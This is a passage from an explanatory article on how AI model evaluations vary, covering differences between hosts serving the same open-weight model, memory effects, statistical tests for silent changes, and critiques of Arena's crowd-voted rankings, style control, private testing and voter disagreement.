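The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so any company with the hardware can run it and sell access. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23 companies offered DeepSeek-V3.1 in a sample from late 2025. The hosts differed in speed, how they handled errors and how much text they accepted, so a document short enough for one could be too long for another. The researchers did not measure the quality of the answers. They work for a company that routes requests between hosts and therefore has an interest in such differences.

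In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) checked whether hosts were running the models they advertised. A model that answers "petrichor" when asked to name a smell tends to give that answer again, so its answers can help identify it. Forty one-word answers identified the right model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. In October, in an audit that cost $7.20, Parikh put 96 such questions, four times each, to 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Each endpoint is one host's version of one model.

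Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the advertised model. One advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick served Google's Gemma 4 instead, and returned that name when asked. Another behaved like the advertised model with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unresolved. Outright substitution was therefore rare in this sample.

Differences in settings were more common. Eighteen of the 92 matching endpoints still answered differently from other hosts of the same model. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before nearly every answer at 11 of its 15 endpoints, never at three, and on 38% of calls at the last one. Nineteen endpoints also charged for more input than other hosts did for the same message, which suggests that they had added text or formatted the prompt differently. Parikh did not check whether the answers were correct. But if reasoning affects DeepSeek's results as much as it affected GPT-6 Astra's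 in the standard harness, customers of different hosts could get very different results on hard problems.

### Memory and personalisation

Two people can get different answers from the same model on the same day because some products store information about each user and add it to later prompts. Benchmarks normally don't measure this effect, because they send each question to a model with no record of previous conversations.

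Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in to their own accounts, paste in 13 prompts and return the answers. They also sent the prompts to the underlying models through the API. Tesla appeared in 93% of the API answers to a request for company recommendations, but in only 35% of the answers users received. On one medical question, users between them received all four possible answers.

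This comparison can't show how much memory contributed, because a chat product also has its own hidden instructions and settings. The researchers had also picked benchmark questions that the models already answered inconsistently. A second experiment, which separates the causes better, put either an old conversation or a description of a user before 514 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and repeated this for ten simulated users. Scores varied by about as much as the 3.7 points that separated first from fifth place on one public leaderboard. The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old now, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones. A tester can remove the effect by turning memory off, but the results will then apply to a version of the product that many people don't use.

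### How to test for a silent change

Someone who suspects a service has got worse needs test results from before the suspicion began. The tester chooses a fixed set of prompts and a marking scheme, runs the set many times, and repeats it later with the same model name, effort, harness version and memory settings. Runs should use several accounts and times of day, since a fault like Anthropic's can persist within one session.

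The number of runs depends on the drop that the tester wants to detect. If the success rate is *p*₁ before and *p*₂ after, each period needs roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

runs. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| Success rate falls from 80% to | Runs needed in each period |
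|---|---|
| 60% | about 80 |
| 70% | about 290 |
| 75% | about 1,090 |
| 77% | about 2,940 |

The formula treats runs as independent, and repeating the same prompts in both periods can somewhat reduce the number of runs needed. The formula also shows why the early stage of Anthropic's routing fault was so hard to detect. With the invented figures above, an evaluator who sampled all traffic would have needed nearly 250,000 runs in each period when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, and about 680 at the peak of 16%. A user whose requests kept going to a bad server could have detected the change in about 20 runs. A tester who checks every day should expect one or two false alarms a month at the 5% significance level.

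Comparing outputs can take much less work than grading them. Parikh used a permutation test, which measures how far apart two endpoints' answers are, then randomly shuffles the labels showing which endpoint gave each answer and measures the distance again. If almost none of 1,000 shuffles gives a distance as large as the real one, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 96 endpoints, a 5% threshold would flag about five even if all of them were identical to their peers, so Parikh corrected for the number of tests.

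*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) applies the same idea to a single token. It compares the probabilities that two endpoints assign to the first token of an answer, which carry more information than the chosen token alone. Not every host reveals these probabilities. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) works without them if the auditor can run a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the auditor ranks one answer from the host among many from the copy. If the two systems are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest, and clustering at one end suggests that they differ. The method can use ordinary prompts, so a dishonest host can't easily identify the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

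A single changed answer doesn't prove that a model has changed. Parikh cites an experiment in which Qwen3 235B gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 attempts, at a setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Even a statistically clear difference isn't proof, because different chips or software versions can alter the output, as *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes. In another study that Parikh cites, hosts ran the right model but added a hidden prompt, and two tests rejected them 67% and 53% of the time as a result. The tests were wrong about the model, but the hidden prompt did change the system that customers were served.

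A difference between served systems does not necessarily mean that one is worse. *DiFR* (2025) found that companies' hosted versions of Llama 3.1 8B differed substantially from a reference version, but warned that harmless choices, such as how a host formats a conversation, could be the reason.

Researchers had already argued about this in 2023, when many users thought GPT-4 had got worse. That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared its March and June versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its code answers that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. People quickly spread news of the paper as proof that users had been right.

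Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour does not show a loss of capability. Every number in the test was prime, so if a model switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime", its score would fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero without the model getting any worse at arithmetic. Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, so the behaviour had clearly changed. The code score fell because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted any answer with those marks as a failure. A person reading the code in a chat window would have seen nothing wrong, but a developer whose program ran the answers automatically would have seen the program fail.

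## How crowd voting produces a single ranking

The best-known attempt to combine many people's judgments of AI models is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and Arena turns their votes into a ranking. This avoids some problems with posts about new models, because the model's name can't sway the voter and a satisfied user can vote as easily as an annoyed one. In April 2025, Willison wrote that people were using Arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

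### From a prompt to a score

A visitor types a prompt, and two models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the names appear and votes from a separate mode in which users pick the two models themselves.

Arena then discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a limit on very common prompts (which removes about 10% of votes) and a filter for conversations in which the user tries to identify the model (which catches less than 4%). Another filter removes votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

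The remaining votes go into a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one score and predicts votes from the differences between scores. If *d* is A's score minus B's, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

*P*(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Score difference | Odds that the higher model wins | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51% |
| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
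| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Software searches for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction.

The formula lets Arena rank models that voters have rarely or never compared directly. Suppose A beats C three times for each loss, and B beats C twice for each loss. A's score is then 191 points above C's and B's is 120 above C's, so A leads B by about 70 points. The formula predicts that A will beat B about three times for every two losses, even if nobody has compared them.

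On November 22, 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven more than the next model, which gives it a predicted win rate of 51% against that model. The fifteenth model was 34 points behind the leader, so the leader should win about 55% of votes against it. If many users each compared the leader with the fifteenth model on ten prompts, only about half of them would see the leader win more than five times. Users can therefore be expected to disagree sometimes about the leading chat models, even if they all have the same tastes.

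### Who votes, and on what

Anyone can vote as often as they like. Arena says its voters include AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. These voters are not a sample of any particular population, and a person who votes every day has more influence than one who votes once.

The voters also choose the prompts. When Arena introduced a ranking for expert-level prompts in November 2025, such prompts made up 5.5% of the total, while about a third met its looser definition of "hard". Someone who uses models only for expert work therefore gets an overall ranking based mostly on other kinds of request. (Arena also publishes rankings for particular subjects and occupations.)

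The mix of prompts can change even if voters' tastes don't. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons of two models, and in May it added those votes to its rankings. The new prompts were longer and harder on average, and more of them involved coding. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly, much as the average shifted when the crowd changed in the invented example of front-end and maintenance work.

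In these votes, people also favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena estimated both biases and removed them from the scores.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, more than triple its level in December. The customers include the companies whose models Arena ranks, so Arena has an interest in keeping them happy. That doesn't show that it favours anyone, and outsiders can check part of its work because it publishes its ranking code and some of its data.

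Pairwise votes work less well for long jobs, since few people will read two agents' work on the same project. In June 2026, Arena therefore launched an agent ranking that doesn't use such votes. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records signals such as whether the user praises the work or complains, whether the agent carries out corrections, and how it handles failed commands. Random assignment stops people from saving their hardest jobs for one model.

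Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which combines several such signals from about 1.06 million sessions, ranked Anthropic's Fable 5.2 first on November 22. Fable 5.2 ranked eighth in text that day. Opus 5.5 at high effort was five points ahead of it in text but 172 points behind it in coding. The coding points don't translate into win rates, but the reversal fits Mowshowitz's view that Fable 5.2 is worth using mainly for difficult work.

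### What a single score assumes

A single Bradley–Terry score assumes that every vote reflects the same preference, plus some chance variation. Under that assumption, if model A usually beats model B and B usually beats model C, A must beat C even more often. Votes from people who want different things may not follow that pattern.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when the formula ignores such differences. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data, such as who the voter is or whether the voter was judging accuracy or tone. They proved that, given unlimited votes on evenly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by its average share of the vote against the others.

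The Borda winner can differ from the majority's favourite. Suppose 55% of voters like terse answers and rank three invented models in the order A, B, C. The other 45% like full explanations and rank them B, C, A. Each cell below gives the share of votes that the model on the left wins.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
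| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Most voters' first choice is A, and A beats each of the other models in a head-to-head vote. But B has the highest average win rate, because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these results puts B 92 points above A, which implies that B would win 63% of votes against A, but it wins only 45%.

If Arena removed C from the data, A would lead B by 35 points, even though no voter had changed their mind. A model's position can therefore depend on which other models are in the ranking.

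B may be the better winner for a company that must give all its staff the same model, because nobody ranks B last, while 45% rank A last. But someone choosing for herself needs to know which voters share her preferences, and the ranking doesn't show that.

Votes also don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and her co-authors give the example of an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out a grant for poorer students, while the poorer students badly need that information. Most votes favor leaving the grant out, even though mentioning it does more good on average. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

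They also tested the problem on real data, in which half the judgments favoured the more helpful answer and half the more harmless one. They measured how often a scoring model preferred an answer in which a chatbot had been tricked into giving harmful content. The rate was 52% for a scorer trained on the helpfulness judgments, 4% for one trained on the harmlessness judgments, and 25% for one trained on both, which matched neither group's standard.

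Differences between voters don't always distort a ranking. If people's tastes vary in the same way for every model, the Bradley–Terry order matches the order of average benefit. The theorem doesn't establish how much voters disagree about current models, so that has to be measured.

### Whether style is part of quality

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer, or because it has headings and bold text. Arena's ranking can adjust for this with style control, which adds the differences in presentation to the formula:

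log-odds that A wins = A's score − B's score + *g*₁ × (difference in length) + *g*₂ × (difference in bold text) + …

The software estimates the scores and the *g* values together from the votes. If answers with more bold text tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, *g*₂ will be positive, and models that use a lot of bold text will get less credit for their wins.

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined such effects in 137,113 votes on 116 models, excluding ties. The votes came from Compar:IA, a French government website that works much like Arena. (Zilinskas works for Compar:IA.) An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, a typical difference, had 19% higher odds of winning. Between two otherwise equal models, that raises the win rate from 50% to 54%. This is equivalent to about 30 points, nearly the gap between first and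 fifteenth place in Arena's text ranking.

The 19% shouldn't be taken as the effect of bold text alone. Bold text, headings, lists and length tend to occur together, so the estimate for each can include the effects of any others the formula leaves out. When the formula included no other formatting, the figure for bold was 27%. When the researchers also added length, vocabulary and sentence structure, it fell to 11%. This fuller analysis used the 127,092 votes with complete measurements, and it found that answers with more varied vocabulary also did better, by 17% per standard deviation.

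The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. In Compar:IA's public ranking, which has its own style control, GPT-5.3 was 47th in July without that control and first with it.

The researchers found no evidence that style control makes the rankings track capability better. They compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes, mainly the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines performance on many tests and on which they could match 38 models. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index (1 would be perfect agreement), the ranking adjusted for formatting 0.70, and the fully adjusted one 0.64. The pattern was similar on most of the six other benchmarks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.3 was missing from the main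 comparison, so the study can't show whether it deserved its jump to first place.

Style control removes a bias if voters favour attractive formatting that adds nothing. But a better model may also organise its answers better, and then the same adjustment removes credit it deserves. Evaluators can't distinguish these explanations using the votes alone, because nobody varied the formatting while keeping the content the same.

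Among shorter answers, an extra standard deviation of length went with 45% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6% among longer answers. Voters may want complete answers rather than long ones, though a preference for length itself might also weaken as answers get longer. Bold text mattered much less after several turns of conversation than after one (7% against 30%, counting only formatting). Perhaps voters rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. But users decide whether to continue, so the longer conversations may differ in other ways.

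The value of formatting also depends on the task. Code blocks showed almost no effect across all votes, but when the researchers sorted prompts roughly by keyword, code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing requests. Even within coding, formatting marks that help a person read an answer can break a program that runs it, as happened in the 2023 test of GPT-4. Because formatting improves answers for some uses and worsens them for others, no single adjustment for it can suit both.

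In August 2025, Arena left style control off by default in its search ranking because style affected votes differently there. The French researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A large gap between a model's two ranks is a sign that its position depends on how much the reader cares about presentation.

### Private testing and unequal sampling

Companies can affect the ranking through what they submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which combined data on two million comparisons and 243 models, found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Arena under code names and could choose which result to make public. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's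 models less often than rival models.

Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner probably scored high by chance. Arena replied that this effect is small, about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and disappears as new votes come in. It said a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily.

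A rough calculation supports Arena's claim about the size of the effect. With 3,000 votes on evenly matched pairs, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the top score among 50 equally good versions will be about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model, the top score among 27 versions will be about 22 points too high.

Such a boost barely affects the predicted win rate, since a model with an 11-point lead is expected to win 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. But the top models' scores are so close that 11 extra points would have moved Fable 5.2 from eighth to third in the November text ranking. The boost therefore helps a company that wants to advertise its rank much more than it helps the company's users.

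Arena also argued that helping companies find their best version is good. If the versions really differ, choosing the one that voters prefer improves the product for people like those voters, but it may do little for people with other needs.

The critics also objected to how often Arena showed each company's models. On some days, up to 34% of comparisons involved a model from OpenAI or Google, ten times the highest rate for the research institute Allen AI. Overall, Google and OpenAI received about 19% and 20% of the data, while 83 models with openly published parameters together received about 30%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience, and that every company may test as many versions as its capacity allows.

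A company whose models appear more often in Arena gets more prompts and votes to learn from. In an experiment by Singh's team, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70% lifted its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions drawn from Arena. Arena pointed out that an AI judge scores that test, so the result doesn't show a similar gain among human voters. It does suggest that companies can train for the kinds of prompts Arena's users write.

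Unequal sampling can affect the scores too. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for pairs that meet too often, but it can't supply the missing votes when a model has left the site. Those votes can matter because, as the example of A, B and C shows, a third model's presence can decide which of two others ranks higher. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models named only 47.

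Arena has since changed some of its rules. It now publishes a list of retired models. If it tested a model before release, it marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But it still lets companies test several versions privately and withdraw them, which the critics wanted it to forbid.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Even with honest votes and equal treatment, the order at the top can be fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched Arena's data for the votes that most affected the order of the leading models and found that removing just a handful was enough to change which model came first. Rankings from MT-Bench, a smaller comparison with expert judges and carefully written questions, were considerably more stable.

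This is a worst case, since the researchers looked for the most influential votes. Losing the same number at random would usually change nothing. The result also partly reflects how close the leading models are. Arena acknowledges near-ties by giving each model a range of possible ranks as well as a single rank. To find the best rank in the range, Arena counts only the rivals that are clearly ahead after allowing for the uncertainty in both scores. To find the worst, it counts every rival that might be ahead.

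That range accounts only for chance, though, and a ranking that is unlikely to be due to chance can still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose A wins 50.5% of 57,000 votes against B. A lead that large would be unlikely if the models were equally popular. Yet A has only 570 more wins than B, so removing 571 of A's wins, about 1% of the votes, would put B in front. With 5.7 million votes and the same percentages, chance could not plausibly explain the lead, but removing about 1% of the votes would still reverse the order. Collecting more votes gives Arena a more precise estimate of what its crowd prefers on average, but it doesn't make that preference stronger or more widely shared.

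## How much voters really disagree

Suppose model A wins 64% of its votes against model B, which would put it about 100 points ahead on Arena. Everyone might lean slightly towards A, choosing it in about 64 comparisons out of 100, or 64% of people might always prefer A while the rest always prefer B. Arena would record the same votes either way. In the first case, A is the better choice for everyone, but in the second, more than a third of people should use B. Statisticians call real differences of this kind, between people or between tasks, heterogeneity.

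Asking each person the same question twice would show whether a 64–36 split comes from a shared leaning or from fixed favourites that differ between people. With a shared leaning, a person's two votes would agree only 54% of the time (0.64² + 0.36²), while people with fixed favourites would give the same answer every time. Arena's data rarely allow this check. In its January 2024 data, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*). One vote per person can't always reveal which model benefits people most on average, but Aiyer and Shao proved that a modest number of repeated votes per person and task is enough. That number rises by only a roughly fixed amount each time the gap between the models halves.

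Without repeated votes, researchers group the votes they have by language, voter, age or subject, and compare the groups' rankings. Some differences will appear even if everyone has the same tastes, because small samples give different rankings by chance. A study can show real differences between groups only if the groups differ more than random groups would, or if the differences help predict votes kept out of the analysis.

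### Five rankings that fit nearly every vote

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models and concluded that the overall ranking hides "coherent but conflicting subpopulations". They fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking, the kind Arena uses, to every language, language family, task and combination of these with at least 50 votes, which gave them 389 rankings including the overall one. They then looked for a small set of rankings that covered most votes, counting a vote as covered if a ranking gave the actual winner at least a chosen probability. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21% at the same threshold.

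That sounds like five kinds of voter, but five meaningless rankings would do as well. A random ordering places the winner of a vote above the loser half the time. If the five orderings are random but confident, the chance that all of them get a vote wrong is 1 in 32, so together they cover

1 − (1/2)⁵ = 96.9%

of the votes. Two rankings are enough if someone picks them deliberately. Any confident ordering and its exact reverse will cover every vote between them. The measure is this generous because one fitting ranking in the set is enough, and nobody has to say beforehand which ranking belongs to which voter. A ranking fitted to Malay prompts can get credit for an English speaker's vote on Python code.

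Small groups tend to produce confident rankings whether or not their members agree. In a group with 50 votes, each of the 52 models appears about twice on average. If a model wins both times, it has no losses to lower its score, so the fit rates it as almost unbeatable. Fifty votes are also too few to connect all 52 models through comparisons. Moondra and colleagues give an example from the votes on Italian creative writing, where Llama 4 Maverick had beaten GPT-4.1 mini and o3 had beaten an experimental Amazon model. The fit ranked all four models even though nobody had compared a model from one pair with a model from the other.

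The researchers found that scores spread up to a hundred times wider within language groups than in the overall ranking, and interpreted this as agreement among people who share a language. But the language groups are also much smaller. The 116 languages average fewer than 1,000 votes each, while the ten task groups, which showed no such spread, average at least 8,900. The researchers also compared each group's ranking with the overall one on the same votes they had used to fit the group's ranking, which favours the group's ranking even if the group is chosen at random.

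A fair baseline would shuffle the language labels among the votes, so that each fake language has as many votes as the real one. The paper's charts include random groups, whose scores vary much less than the languages' scores. But the researchers don't state how many votes the random groups contained, and larger groups would vary less simply because of their size. They also didn't test any ranking on held-out votes, which would have shown whether the confident predictions were correct.

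Their own results give a reason for doubt. Their simpler search method needed five rankings to cover 95% of votes when a ranking only had to put the winner first. It needed just seven when a ranking had to give the winner a 95% chance of winning, though few real voters are that predictable. The seven included rankings for Latin, Malay and Arabic coding prompts, but none for English.

Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel, because someone else voted the opposite way on the same two models. The shared leaning of 64 to 36 produces exactly this figure, since B's 36 wins in every 100 votes cancel 36 of A's, for a total of 72. Fixed favourites in the same proportions also produce it, so we can't use the figure to distinguish between the two. It mainly measures how close the models are, and Arena makes close contests more common by pairing models of similar rank.

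They also write that the leader would win only 53% of votes against the 50th model, based on a 50-point gap on Arena's website. On Arena's scale, a 50-point gap means a 57% win rate. In their own fit, first place and 50th are 268 points apart, which means the leader would win well over half the votes, either 66% or 82% depending on which of the paper's two formulas applies.

### Languages and held-out votes

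Speakers of different languages may still disagree about models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a better way, although one of its figures has the same weakness as those above. For the five model pairs that language groups disputed most, two randomly chosen groups disagreed about which model was better 42% to 47% of the time. Chance alone would give about 50% for two equally good models, even without selecting the most disputed pairs.

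In their main experiment, the researchers used 80% of the votes to choose a mix of models to recommend, each with its own probability, to maximize the win rate of the worst-served language group. The standard version of their method recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro to everyone. The new mix also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On the held-out 20% of votes, the worst-served groups did better than under the standard method, and the best-served did slightly worse.

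Chance patterns in the first set of votes would not reappear in the second, so some of the difference between languages is probably real. But part of the gain may have come from relying on several models instead of one, which also made the results steadier. Repeating the experiment with shuffled language labels would show how much of the gain came from using several models.

Even a real difference in rankings between languages doesn't necessarily mean that voters' tastes differ. If a model writes good English and poor Polish, voters who want the same thing will rank it differently in the two languages.

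### Rankings for single users

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used 2023 Arena data covering 20 models to rank the models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. They then correlated each user's ranking with the overall one (1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation). The average correlation was 0.04 when they used the Bradley–Terry model and 0.43 when they used Elo, a rating formula from chess that adjusts the two models' scores after every vote. They concluded that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

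Both figures come from the same votes, so if people's preferences were unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo scores should not have shown a clear link either. The Bradley–Terry fits must have lost information from the votes. This could easily happen with so few votes, because a model that wins its only two or three contests can rank at the top for that user. Elo moves a score by at most 32 points per vote, so a lucky win distorts the ranking less. The researchers suggest that the Bradley–Terry model captures individual preferences better, but greater sensitivity to luck would produce the same gap.

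They tested whether the average correlations differed from zero. To show that users disagree, they needed to test whether the correlations were lower than identical users would produce. A simulation can answer that:

1. Assume that every user shares the tastes in the overall ranking.
2. Keep the pairs of models that each real user saw, but replace each vote with a random one, using the win probabilities (and ties) that the overall ranking implies.
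3. Fit a ranking to each simulated user with the same software, and correlate it with the overall ranking.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and compare the simulated averages with 0.04 and 0.43.

If the real averages fall inside the simulated range, the data give no evidence that users differ. If they fall well below it, users probably do differ.

The 115 users averaged 59 prompts each, so each user saw each model about six times. Suppose the models' true win rates are spread evenly from 30% to 70%. A rough calculation shows that users with identical preferences would then have an average correlation with the true ranking of only about 0.5, and those with 25 votes would average less than 0.4. If the true win rates run from 20% to 80%, the average rises to about 0.7. The observed 0.43 is therefore slightly or well below what such users would produce, depending on how far apart the 2023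 models really were.

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict users' rankings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. This approach is promising because luck in voting shouldn't depend on how someone writes. Their predictions had less error than the average ranking did, by 35% for Elo scores and 12% for Bradley–Terry scores. But they measured this on just 18 users, the same 18 they had used to choose the design of the prediction software, so the improvement may not hold for new users.

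### Age, politics and ethnicity

Arena knows little about its voters. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) instead recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for HUMAINE, the project described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants, so its business benefits from a finding that it matters who votes. Prolific has published the data, so others can check the results.

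Participants picked a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then chose the better model, or a tie, on four qualities and overall. The study covered 28 models and 22 groups of participants, each defined by country and either age, ethnicity or politics. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with an estimated 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28.

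They measured disagreement by how far a model's rank in one group differed, on average, from its overall rank.

| Groups defined by | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Some of this must be chance. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so a model appeared in roughly 130 to 190. A win rate from 130 votes has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and many of the lower-ranked models are too close to separate even with all the data. The researchers used partial pooling, which reduces such errors by pulling each group's estimates towards the overall result, but they don't report how far ranks would shift if someone shuffled ages among participants.

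Even so, age probably makes a real difference. The groups were similar in size, so chance should have shifted ranks by similar amounts for age, politics and ethnicity, but the shift for age was about twice as large. The pattern also appeared in both countries. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55.

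Everyone chose their own topic, so the two age groups may have tested Magistral on different things. The result therefore doesn't show that older people dislike its answers to the questions younger people ask. An experimenter could test that by showing people of all ages the same conversations.

The shifts for politics and ethnicity may be mostly due to chance. There is a little more evidence of a real shift for ethnicity, because Khalaf and colleagues repeated their held-out test on HUMAINE's ethnic groups and again improved the result for the worst-served group.

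People also ranked the models differently depending on the quality they were judging. Grok 3 came second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Two people who agree about every quality can still disagree about which model is better if one cares about reasoning and the other about tone. Differences in some qualities rarely show in an ordinary conversation. Participants declared a tie 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner. Most of these conversations were requests for information, where a model has few chances to behave unethically.

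The low overall rate of ties doesn't prove that voters had firm preferences. In Arena's data, voters picked a winner 79% of the time on over 1,000 prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there", compared with 72.5% of the time across all prompts.

### Kinds of prompt

Those figures come from *Who Defines "Best"?*, in which Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 53 categories using language models and clustering software, then corrected the categories by hand. They ranked the models by win rate in each category and compared each ranking with the overall one.

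| Category | Correlation with overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple queries and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web front-end | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

The correlations alone don't prove much. An average category has about 70 decisive votes per model, few enough that chance can reorder models of similar quality. The researchers adjusted for small samples but didn't report the correlations that randomly formed categories would produce.

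Which models changed rank is better evidence of real disagreement. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Chance is unlikely to lift three models from one company together, because it should affect unrelated models as often as related ones.

The clearest case is MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model that ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 votes and lost 30. Its win rate there differed from its win rate elsewhere by more than eight standard errors. With 53 models and 53 categories, there are about 2,800 comparisons, so some large differences will occur by chance, but even a strict correction for all of them would require only about 4.3 standard errors. The finer results are less secure. The researchers also reported that the model did unusually well at algebra (5.4 standard errors) and advanced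 number theory (4.2), but with 400 small clusters the same correction requires about 4.7, so only the algebra result passes.

The best evidence that the prompt matters comes from predicting new votes. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), Frick, Chen and colleagues trained a language model to read a prompt and produce a ranking for that prompt alone, then tested it on 41,507 held-out Arena votes. The overall ranking predicted these votes somewhat better than guessing, and the prompt-specific rankings improved on the overall ranking by several times that margin. Because the model had not seen these votes in training, it could not have achieved this improvement by memorising chance patterns.

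Knowing the prompt can help predict votes even when the same model is best on every prompt. One model may be slightly better than another on easy questions and much better on hard ones. Voters would then favor it more strongly on the hard questions, but everyone should still use it for both.

The top model varies less between categories of prompt than the rest of the ranking does. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) lists the top two models in each of five categories of Arena prompt. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro leads in four, and ChatGPT-4o leads in the fifth. Someone who used Gemini 2.5 Pro for everything would have had the top model, or another version of it, for most kinds of prompt, but choosing between lower-ranked models would have required knowing the task.

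Some votes also conflict because voters make mistakes. Jung and colleagues had two language models mark the answers to 2,773 mathematical questions and kept the 2,143 cases where the models agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. They tended to make mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations such as taxes and discounts. If a voter prefers wrong answers because he hasn't checked them, a personal ranking built from his votes would preserve his errors, not reflect unusual needs. When both answers were right, voters picked a winner 56% of the time, which may reflect a real preference for one explanation over another.

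### Which differences survive

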